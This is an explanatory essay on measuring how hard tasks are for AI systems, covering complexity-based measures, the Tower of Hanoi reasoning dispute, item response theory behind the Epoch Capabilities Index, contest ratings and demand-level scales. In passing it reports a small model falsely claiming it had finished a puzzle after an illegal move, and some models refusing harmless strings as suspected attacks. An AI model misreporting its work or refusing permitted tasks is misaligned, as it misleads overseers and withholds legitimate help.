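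*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) includes the work of running and checking candidate policies in its measure of difficulty, which is the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find and verify an acceptable policy. Checking can take many trials. For example, when an animal has to pick the panel with fewer dots, guessing succeeds half the time, so a few correct choices don't prove that a policy is better than guessing.

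He also points out that a single question has no difficulty of its own. The sum 30 + 0 is easy as an instance of addition, but any single sum is easy for a policy that has stored its answer. The same is true of a fixed set of questions, so calculated difficulty only makes sense for a task that can keep producing new instances.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi shows how much these quantities can differ. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. One short rule solves it for any number of disks: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the others on top of it. Moving all but the largest disk is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same rule applies again until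 a single disk is left. With n disks, this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Suppose that a program for this rule is 200 bits long and that each move takes one step.

| | 10 disks | 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the shortest solution | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Possible arrangements of the disks | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |
| Length of the program | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Log₂ of the running time | 10 | 20 |
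| Levin's measure | 210 bits | 220 bits |

The larger puzzle is about a thousand times as hard by the number of moves, and 59,049 times as hard by the number of arrangements a blind search might have to examine. The two are equally hard by description length, because the same program solves both (apart from a bit or so to state the number of disks). The logarithm of the running time only doubles, and Levin's measure rises by less than 5%.

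Which difficulty figure is appropriate depends on the test-taker. In the Tower of Hanoi, 20 disks are no harder than 10 for somebody who has to discover the rule, and a computer that already has the program prints either solution almost at once. But length matters a great deal for somebody who knows the rule and has to write out every move. With a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, that person has a 36% chance of finishing 10 disks without a mistake and practically no chance of finishing 20.

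### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known 2025 argument about AI reasoning depended largely on this distinction. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, enlarging each until the models failed. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

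Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

Some results in "The Illusion of Thinking" suggest that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11.

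Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, and one is plainly correct. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists with six or more pairs and three seats, so the Apple team had marked models as wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

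The objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 12-disk solution, but most models failed before they reached nine disks. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early, citing one that wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only part of the solution at a time, and the model still had trouble at around eight disks. In River Crossing, by contrast, it solved cases with more than 100 pairs after the researchers removed the impossible ones.

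Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models evidently knew the rule, but they may not have worked it out themselves, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. So neither side's Hanoi results are strong evidence about whether the models can find solutions to unfamiliar problems.

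The long versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle tested whether a model can carry out a known procedure hundreds of times without a mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the puzzle with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one, continued for another 40 moves, and wrote that it had finished.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the 20-disk puzzle (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They gave the models the rule, asked for one move per call, and accepted a move only when enough separate calls agreed on it. This repeated checking removed the errors that had been the obstacle, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. A forecaster who had graded the puzzles by length in June would have rated this one a thousand times harder than the 10-disk puzzle, which the best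 models were then failing.

Solution length can also make a hard problem look easy. In Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Lawsen notes that the number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, but finding the shortest solution is *NP-hard*, so every known method can need exponentially more computing as blocks are added.

### Two technical objections

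Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a program that prints a string proves that the string's complexity is at most the length of that program. To prove that no shorter program exists, we would have to know what every shorter program prints, and we have no general method for determining which of them will ever stop. Estimates of complexity are therefore either exact or too high, and we seldom know which. Ordinary compression software can't distinguish the first million digits of pi from random digits, but a short program can print them. An evaluator who didn't recognise the digits would badly overrate the difficulty of continuing them.

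Levin's measure, Kt, can be computed in principle. Once we have found a program with a Kt of 30 bits, we can ignore any program that runs for more than 2³⁰ steps, so the search ends. In practice, each extra bit doubles the work, and an exhaustive search becomes infeasible long before 200 bits.

The other objection is that complexity depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The difference is at most the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it could easily reverse the order of series with difficulties of 9, 12 and 14.

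Universal intelligence is even more sensitive to the choice of reference machine, because it gives most of the weight to the simplest environments, where a fixed difference in bits matters most. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents and simple machines. Hernández-Orallo argues that virtually any performance measure can be produced by choosing the right machine.

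Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores almost the maximum. For an agent that never does anything, we can design a machine on which the shortest programs describe environments that reward inaction and permanently punish anything else. Those environments receive nearly all the weight, so the idle agent scores almost the maximum. Nobody would choose such a machine for a real test, and the proof doesn't show how much sensible machines disagree. But somebody has to decide which machines are sensible, and there is no agreed mathematical way to do it.

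### Computable substitutes

Recent tests replace the exact quantities with estimates. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) estimate the complexity of a short string by running a very large set of small programs and seeing how often they produce it. For longer strings, they combine the estimates for shorter blocks. In their test, a model must write a formula that reproduces each of 100 short binary strings. A genuine formula gets full weight, a list of the positions of the 1s gets a tenth, and a program that simply prints the string gets a hundredth. The score also depends on how much the answer compresses the string.

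GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042 out of 1, entirely by listing positions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 all scored 0.000, with every answer marked wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this as evidence that newer models have got worse at abstraction. That conclusion is hard to believe, since several weaker models got every string right just by printing it. GPT-5.2 can surely copy a short string, so its zero more likely reflects how it interpreted the request or how the test was set up. The scoring is also questionable, because the best program for a short string with no pattern is one that prints it.

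The models did better on sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised formulas, so they prefer binary strings, which are less likely to occur in training data.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, takes the opposite approach and builds common knowledge into the measure. This new version of the C-test uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference machine. The test is made in four steps:

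1. Another language model invents a rule, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element", which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F and so on.
2. A model follows the rule several times, to check that it keeps producing the same series.
3. The program lengthens the visible part of the series until no rival rule of similar cost predicts a different continuation. One rival here is "repeat H, H, L, B, B, C forever".
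4. The program looks for the cheapest hint that enables Qwen3-14B to continue the series correctly.

The difficulty is the size of that hint in bits plus the logarithm of the number of tokens Qwen3-14B uses. Each token in the hint adds −log₂ of the probability that Qwen3-14B assigns to it given the series. A token with a probability of one in eight adds three bits. For a series like 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the hint's size is almost zero because Qwen3-14B can continue the series without one.

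Of 151 invented series, 51 passed every check. Hernández-Orallo tested 12 AI systems on them, and the rank correlation between calculated difficulty and success was −0.79, which is strong for a scale that used none of the systems' answers. Most of that correlation comes from the number of characters in a plain description of the rule, which gives about −0.7 by itself. Leaving out running time only changes the full measure's correlation to −0.78. The full measure has a clearer advantage on the harder half of the series, where its correlation with the success of the six strongest systems was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule.

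The choice of reference machine still matters. When Hernández-Orallo used Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, only 32 series passed, and the correlation for the strongest system, GPT-5.6 Sol, weakened from −0.65 to −0.27. He estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds less than a third of the time above 190 bits, at the top of the scale, but only ten series lie in that range. Anthropic's models refused to answer eight of those ten at least once, perhaps because their safety filters misclassified the strange strings as attacks. Hernández-Orallo used versions of these models that pass refused requests to another model, and the overall correlation stayed at −0.79 when he left out the remaining missing answers.

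Using a language model also reintroduces a human influence, because difficulty on this scale then depends on what people write about, though not on how well they perform. For example, a list of English kings and queens is rated as easy using Qwen3-14B because people have written about them so often.

### Tasks that are rare in the training data

A model's training also affects how hard a task is for it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with tasks that included decoding messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The shortest decoding program is the same in both cases and takes the same number of steps per letter, so neither description length nor running time can account for the gap.

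In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, and improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Reasoning reduced the effect of probability but didn't remove it. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers.

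Rarity may also explain the odd River Crossing result. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs because examples with more than two are scarce on the web, while solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common there. Rarity could also be why GPT-5.4 did worse when Jiang and Zhai reworded their ordering problems, a change that would barely affect the length of the shortest program. Neither study establishes that rarity was the cause, since nobody outside the companies can count how often such problems appeared in the models' training data.

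Results on the new C-test are more mixed. The number of operations a rule was meant to involve correlated with success at −0.60, but the number of facts it required correlated at only −0.16. This difference fits the older idea of difficulty as the length of a procedure, at least when the facts are common knowledge.

An evaluator could try to combine the two influences in one formula:

difficulty for a system = description length + log₂ running time − c × log₂(1 + number of similar training examples)

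The constant c sets how much familiarity helps. If c were 1, a task with 1,023 similar examples would be ten bits easier than one with none. Nobody has established that familiarity works this way, but the formula shows what such a measure would need.

The evaluator would have to search the training data for similar examples, and most leading developers keep that data secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, so researchers could at least try the idea on those. They would also need a rule for deciding which examples are similar. A search for matching words would miss the same puzzle in French and wrongly count a discussion of ciphers in which nobody decodes one.

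Modern systems learn from more than text. During reinforcement learning, a developer can train a model on millions of generated puzzles that appear in no document. A puzzle could then be rare on the web but very familiar to the model, so the evaluator would also need records of this training.

Even with all these records, the evaluator could only estimate c by testing systems and seeing where they fail, and each set of difficulties would apply to only one system. Forecasting would be even harder, because the evaluator would have to guess what developers will train their next models on. For commercially valuable skills, developers are likely to choose tasks that are hard for current models.

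## Estimating difficulty from AI systems' own results

An evaluator who can't search a model's training data can still see which tests the model passes. A test that most AI systems fail is hard for AI systems, whatever the reason. If a system passes tests that most others fail, it is probably strong. Item response theory can estimate each system's ability and each test's difficulty from a table of these results, without any person attempting the tests.

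The best-known example for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes and regularly updates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the logistic model again, except that each benchmark has its own slope and the left-hand side is a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of passing a single task. Ho and colleagues would have preferred results for individual questions, but for many benchmarks only the averages are available.

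### How overlapping tests form one scale

To convert a score to a distance, we invert the equation by taking the natural logarithm of the odds and dividing by the slope. A score of 88% means odds of about 7.3 to 1, and the logarithm of 7.3 is 2.0. For a score of 27%, the logarithm of the odds is −1.0. If the slope is 1, the first model is two units above the benchmark and the second is one unit below it, so they are three units apart.

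The same arithmetic can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose three models have these scores on two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0, Model A is at 0 and Model B is at 2. The hard test is one unit above Model B, at 3, and Model C is one unit above the hard test, at 4. For the missing results, the equation predicts that Model A would score about 5% on the hard test and Model C about 98% on the easy one.

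In practice the analyst doesn't know the slopes beforehand and can't work them out from two models' scores on one test, because a large capability gap and a shallow slope fit those scores as well as a small gap and a steep slope. The analyst needs more models with results on several of the same tests, and such overlap is scarce. Even after dropping every model with three or fewer scores, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of their table was empty.

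A computer does the fitting in a few seconds. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values, called regularisation, discourages extreme estimates where there are few data.

As in any such model, the zero is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

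Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much the slope matters by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems with a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

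Slopes differ partly because of how designers choose questions. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level but reveal little about other models. Spreading the questions over many levels covers more models but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

### The case for the index

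A single benchmark covers only part of the range from weak models to strong ones. GPT-2 is clearly better than GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. The index links such tests through models that took several of them, so it can follow progress over a much longer period. It has no maximum, so it can continue past human performance as long as people can write harder tests and mark the answers. It is also cheap because it mostly reuses existing results, whereas METR paid people for thousands of hours of work to time its tasks.

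The difficulties also reflect what is hard for AI, which can differ from what is hard for people. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles fairly easy, so a scale based on human success would put them near the bottom. The index puts their difficulty about 20 points above the original GPT-4's capability.

Ho and colleagues fitted their model without data on release dates or computing power, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the analysis on 100 random subsets of the benchmarks, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. The estimates also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data to compare. Epoch AI reported that, when it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of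 the time horizon. So a scale built without timing anyone reproduces much of METR's trend, as Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores did for METR's own tasks.

The method can also cover a single field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

But the method can't rate a task until some AI system has at least partly succeeded at it. If every model scores zero, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results equally well. Scores just above zero are not much more informative. On a test with 200 questions, two correct answers give a score of 1% and four give 2%. With a slope of 1, those two extra answers, which could be luck, count for 0.7 units, more than a year of progress at the average rate. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest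 benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. Human time doesn't have this problem, since researchers can time people on tasks that every AI system fails.

### Anthropic's use of the index

Anthropic uses its own version of the index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model, describes fitting the same kind of statistical model to internal benchmark results. Anthropic's best models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where the analysts placed the bend in the trend.

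Anthropic checked whether AI itself had doubled the pace of progress and concluded that it had not. Through interviews with the researchers, it traced the gains that it could identify to human work done without much help from AI. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. Anthropic based its final decision mostly on everyday experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

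The index was useful here as a warning, but the cause of a bend in the curve could not be determined from the curve alone. The size of the bend was also doubtful. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

### Ratings from contests

Head-to-head contests offer another way to rate AI systems without human difficulty. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength:

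P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A competitor with a strength of 3 beats one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Elo ratings, which chess players use, are logarithms of these strengths, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Lewis points out that if every benchmark had the same slope, a model's capability on the index would be an Elo rating from matches against benchmarks.

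The website LMArena ranks models this way, using votes from users who compare two models' answers. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the ratings have no upper limit. Two models that answer every question on a benchmark correctly get the same score, but users may still prefer one model's answers.

Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale, since doubling a competitor's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. But they measure the odds of winning, and a competitor that is only slightly better can win nearly every time. In one of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose more or less at random. Alice's rating would be far above Bob's in the first case and about level with it in the second, although their productivity is the same in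 both. Ratings based on users' votes similarly depend on how well the users can judge the answers.

Contests can also fail to distinguish between the strongest systems. The best chess engines draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers use unbalanced positions to tell the engines apart.

### Where the intervals come from

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this because the size of each step depends on the link function.

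Ho and colleagues also tried a different link function, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data as well as the S-shaped curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, but the two can imply different rates of progress. If the best score on a benchmark is 50% one year, 88% the next and 98% the year after, the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1 gives steady gains of 2.0 and 1.9 units. With the straight line, progress slows sharply, because the second gain is only about a quarter of the first.

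Chess organisations faced the same choice of curve and had enough data to make it. They changed their curve because weaker players won more often than the old one predicted. Lewis argues that AI benchmark results near 0% and 100% are too noisy to settle which curve is right.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the index as a whole. It could change the gap between two similar models but would hardly affect the overall picture. Index scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks would look much the same. This is only limited reassurance, because rank is a poor measure of the pace of progress. If a developer released a hundred small upgrades instead of one big one, the top rank would rise by a hundred places instead of one, even though the final model was the same.

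The relative size of the improvements between OpenAI models depends heavily on the scale used. In a version of the analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, compared with about 30 times on METR's scale of minutes. Many people had been less impressed by the second step than by the first. Ho and colleagues suggest that the data on early models may be too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

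Lewis is more concerned about how benchmarks and AI systems develop together. A benchmark is of little use if all current models pass it or all fail it, so designers aim for questions that separate current models and those expected soon. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, a small improvement would be enough to raise models' scores from 20% to 80%, and scores would climb as quickly as before.

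The index can correct for this by estimating a steeper slope for the narrower benchmarks. This assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched, and Lewis doubts that real benchmarks are so uniform. Mokken scaling, a method from psychology, drops this assumption but gives only the order of the test-takers. Requiring every benchmark to have the same slope would make the intervals more meaningful, because each additional unit of capability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every test. Lewis objects that even this scale would be a good measure of how well systems answer benchmark questions, but may not be a good measure of capability.

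Developers may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with those on which they had not. Models' results were 0.12 units higher on the first group, a small difference that was not statistically significant.

### The disputed acceleration of 2024

These doubts bear on Epoch AI's report that the index's best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI estimates the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models, which first came out in September 2024, and 6 points a year for other models.

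Lewis suggests that a change in the tests may explain at least part of the acceleration. The number of new benchmarks rose sharply from 2024 onwards, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. The average slope, which measures this separation, is about 1.5 times as high for benchmarks released since the start of 2024 as for older ones, or about twice as high without regularisation. The index therefore began to rely on tests that favoured reasoning models just as those models arrived.

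Steeper slopes alone don't create a false acceleration, because the fit accounts for the slopes it estimates. Errors in the slopes could explain the whole effect only if the fit underestimated the steepness of newer benchmarks, relative to older ones, by roughly half. That would be a large error, though the shift towards mathematics and coding could explain some of the effect even if the slopes are right. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive and suggests that the difference in slopes may come from the difficulty of estimating them for older benchmarks. Most test results come from recent models, which score close to 100% on those benchmarks, and slopes are hard to estimate from such scores.

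The main evidence on the other side is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted several kinds of trend to earlier results on each of four measures and checked how well each trend predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a new index of mathematics benchmarks. A separate straight line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for other models, described these three best. The conclusions held after adjusting for how often developers released models, so more frequent releases don't explain the acceleration.

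The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change would be hard to detect.

Lewis, writing four months after this report, explains the same pattern differently. The three measures that accelerated all combine older tests with newer ones that separate models more sharply. METR's suite combines one-step tasks with much longer ones, and the mathematics index combines one benchmark from before 2024 with several later ones that have steeper slopes. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it doesn't mix tests in this way. If Lewis is right, the three measures agree because they share a flaw, and their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration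 than it seems.

Both explanations fit all four results. A direct test would run models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of questions, varied enough that no model scores close to 0% or 100%.

The early part of the trend is also uncertain. In Epoch's published table, the original GPT-4 scores 125.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, released 14 months later, scores 132.3, a rate of about 5.5 points a year. Over the next 18 months, up to Gemini 3 Pro, the rate was 14.6 points a year. But the interval around GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of that interval and the other two scores were right, the earlier rate would have been 14.8 and there would have been no acceleration. The full trend uses many more models and is more reliable than this comparison, but the early models all have wide intervals. Ho and colleagues also tested their method of detecting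 accelerations on simulated histories of perfectly steady progress, and it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

Some of the acceleration is probably real, at least in mathematics and programming, where developers can train models on problems a computer can mark. Epoch warns that the finding may not extend to work that is harder to check. The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed is much less certain, because it relies on the intervals Lewis disputes and on sparse early data.

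### Why old scores change

The index is population-dependent, meaning that a model's score can change when other models are added to the data. This happens because the equation only approximates the results. If it described every result exactly, the estimates would stay the same apart from random error.

One reason an old model's estimated capability can change is that new models' results change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks. Suppose an old model scored 5% on a benchmark that looked extremely hard because no model had done well on it. A new model then scores 60%, although its other results are only slightly better than those of earlier models. The fit then lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty. The old model's 5% is now a low score on an easier test, so its estimated capability falls.

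The fixed points of the scale have a similar effect. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81, OpenAI's o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 puts o3 at 146.7. If new tests raised GPT-5 to 2.75 and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would still be at 150 by definition, but o3 would drop to 144.9 even though its answers were the same.

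The scores of well-tested models have changed little; o3, for example, moved from 146.8 to 147.1 between two versions of Epoch's table. Even so, a developer that wrote a safety threshold of, say, 160 points into its policy would have to specify which version of the index applied. Otherwise, a model could cross the threshold because of other models' test results. A measure based on what each task requires would not have this problem.

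### How human difficulty gets back in

Epoch's index uses no human results, but people choose its benchmarks. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy for the best models. Many of these began as tests of human knowledge and skill. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a mathematics contest for school pupils. When models master such a test, the obvious way to write a harder one is to use problems that more advanced experts find difficult. The index then mostly measures progress from school work to expert work, which is a human ordering of difficulty.

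Even benchmarks that reverse this ordering compare models with people. On SimpleBench, for example, people without special training outscored the leading models of the time. Neither kind of test would reveal an ability that has no human counterpart, because nobody would have thought to write questions about it.

The choice of benchmarks affects the scores as well as the range of topics. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one is better at expert examinations and the other at puzzles that most people find easy. If nine of ten benchmarks are of one kind, the model that is better at that kind will score higher.

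The need to mark answers also limits how far the index can go beyond human ability. Designers usually have to know the right answer, so they favour questions that somebody has already solved. Problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing a formal proof or making a program run faster, don't have this restriction. But an index that relied on them to measure superhuman systems would lean even further towards mathematics and programming.

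## Describing what a task demands

An evaluator can't tell from an AI system's index score why it failed a particular task. Suppose an agent has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. It must understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember which wall it is behind and find a way there. If the agent fails, it may lack any of these abilities. But if it does well on other tasks that require a good memory or a complicated route, it most likely failed because it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist. An evaluator can draw this conclusion without comparing the agent with any other, as long as each task has a *demand level* for each ability, a rating of how much of that ability the task requires.

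### Abilities in the Animal-AI Olympics

The hidden reward example comes from *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023). The approach comes from research on animals and young children, where researchers often have few subjects and so learn about each one by varying the tasks carefully.

Burden and colleagues turned this into a statistical model called a *measurement layout*. It links the features of each task to a profile of the system, which contains its abilities, its biases and a noise level for otherwise unexplained results. A computer then infers which profiles could plausibly have produced the system's successes and failures.

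They applied it to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents look for rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena. The data covered 68 agents and 69 tasks, and the researchers knew nothing about how the agents worked. They described each task by the reward's size, its distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. Leaving out the noise, the equations were roughly:

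navigation success = S(navigation ability − distance and position + left–right bias)

visual success = S(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

chance of getting the reward = navigation success × visual success

S is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. Multiplying the two results means that neither ability can make up for a lack of the other. An agent succeeds 18% of the time if it has a 90% chance of navigating to the reward but a 20% chance of seeing it. An evaluator would choose a different rule for other tasks. For example, we can recognise a friend by face or voice, so good hearing can make up for poor eyesight.

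The agents' success rates ranged from 4% to 99%. Agents that navigated well also tended to see well, but some with mid-range success rates had clearly different strengths, which a single percentage would have hidden.

These scales don't use human performance. Navigation ability runs from 0 to 5.3 in the arena's units of distance, and visual ability from 0 to 1.9 in units of reward size. But the units mean nothing outside the arena, and we can't tell whether a navigation score of 3 is more impressive than a visual score of 1. Someone who understands the tasks also has to choose the features and write new equations for each new kind of test.

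### Eighteen scales for language models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced features of one arena with general scales and had a language model rate the questions on them. They call the set of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

Eleven of its 18 scales describe mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five describe knowledge, including natural science and everyday facts. The remaining two cover features that make a task harder without requiring more ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in places like textbooks and websites. *Volume* is the amount of work. An exercise with ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, has more volume than a single sum but needs no better grasp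 of numbers. A separate rating, *unguessability*, gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

The scales run from 0 to "5+". A rubric describes each level and gives three sample questions. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

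GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A question rated 3 for science may also be rated 5 for logic, and the model may fail it because of the logic, so at each level the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. For Llama-3.1-405B and natural science, this filtering left 3,785 questions, of which the model answered 62% correctly. Its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so its ability is 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower the model's percentage to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each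 level would be the same.

The method is less reliable for strong models. Fitting the curve involves assuming that every model would score zero at an imaginary level 20, and this assumption gets as much weight as all the real data combined. It has little effect on the ability score of a model that fails most level-4 questions. But a model that passes most level-5 questions gets an ability score above 5, and the exact figure depends heavily on the assumption. o1 answered 84% of all questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had very few good questions at the highest level. For stronger models, they propose re-rating the hardest questions with a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+, so that the older ratings can stay as they are.

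### Comparing abilities with demands

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has the abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Suppose the numbers refer to comprehension, logic, science and spatial reasoning:

| | Comprehension | Logic | Science | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
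| Chance of meeting this demand | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

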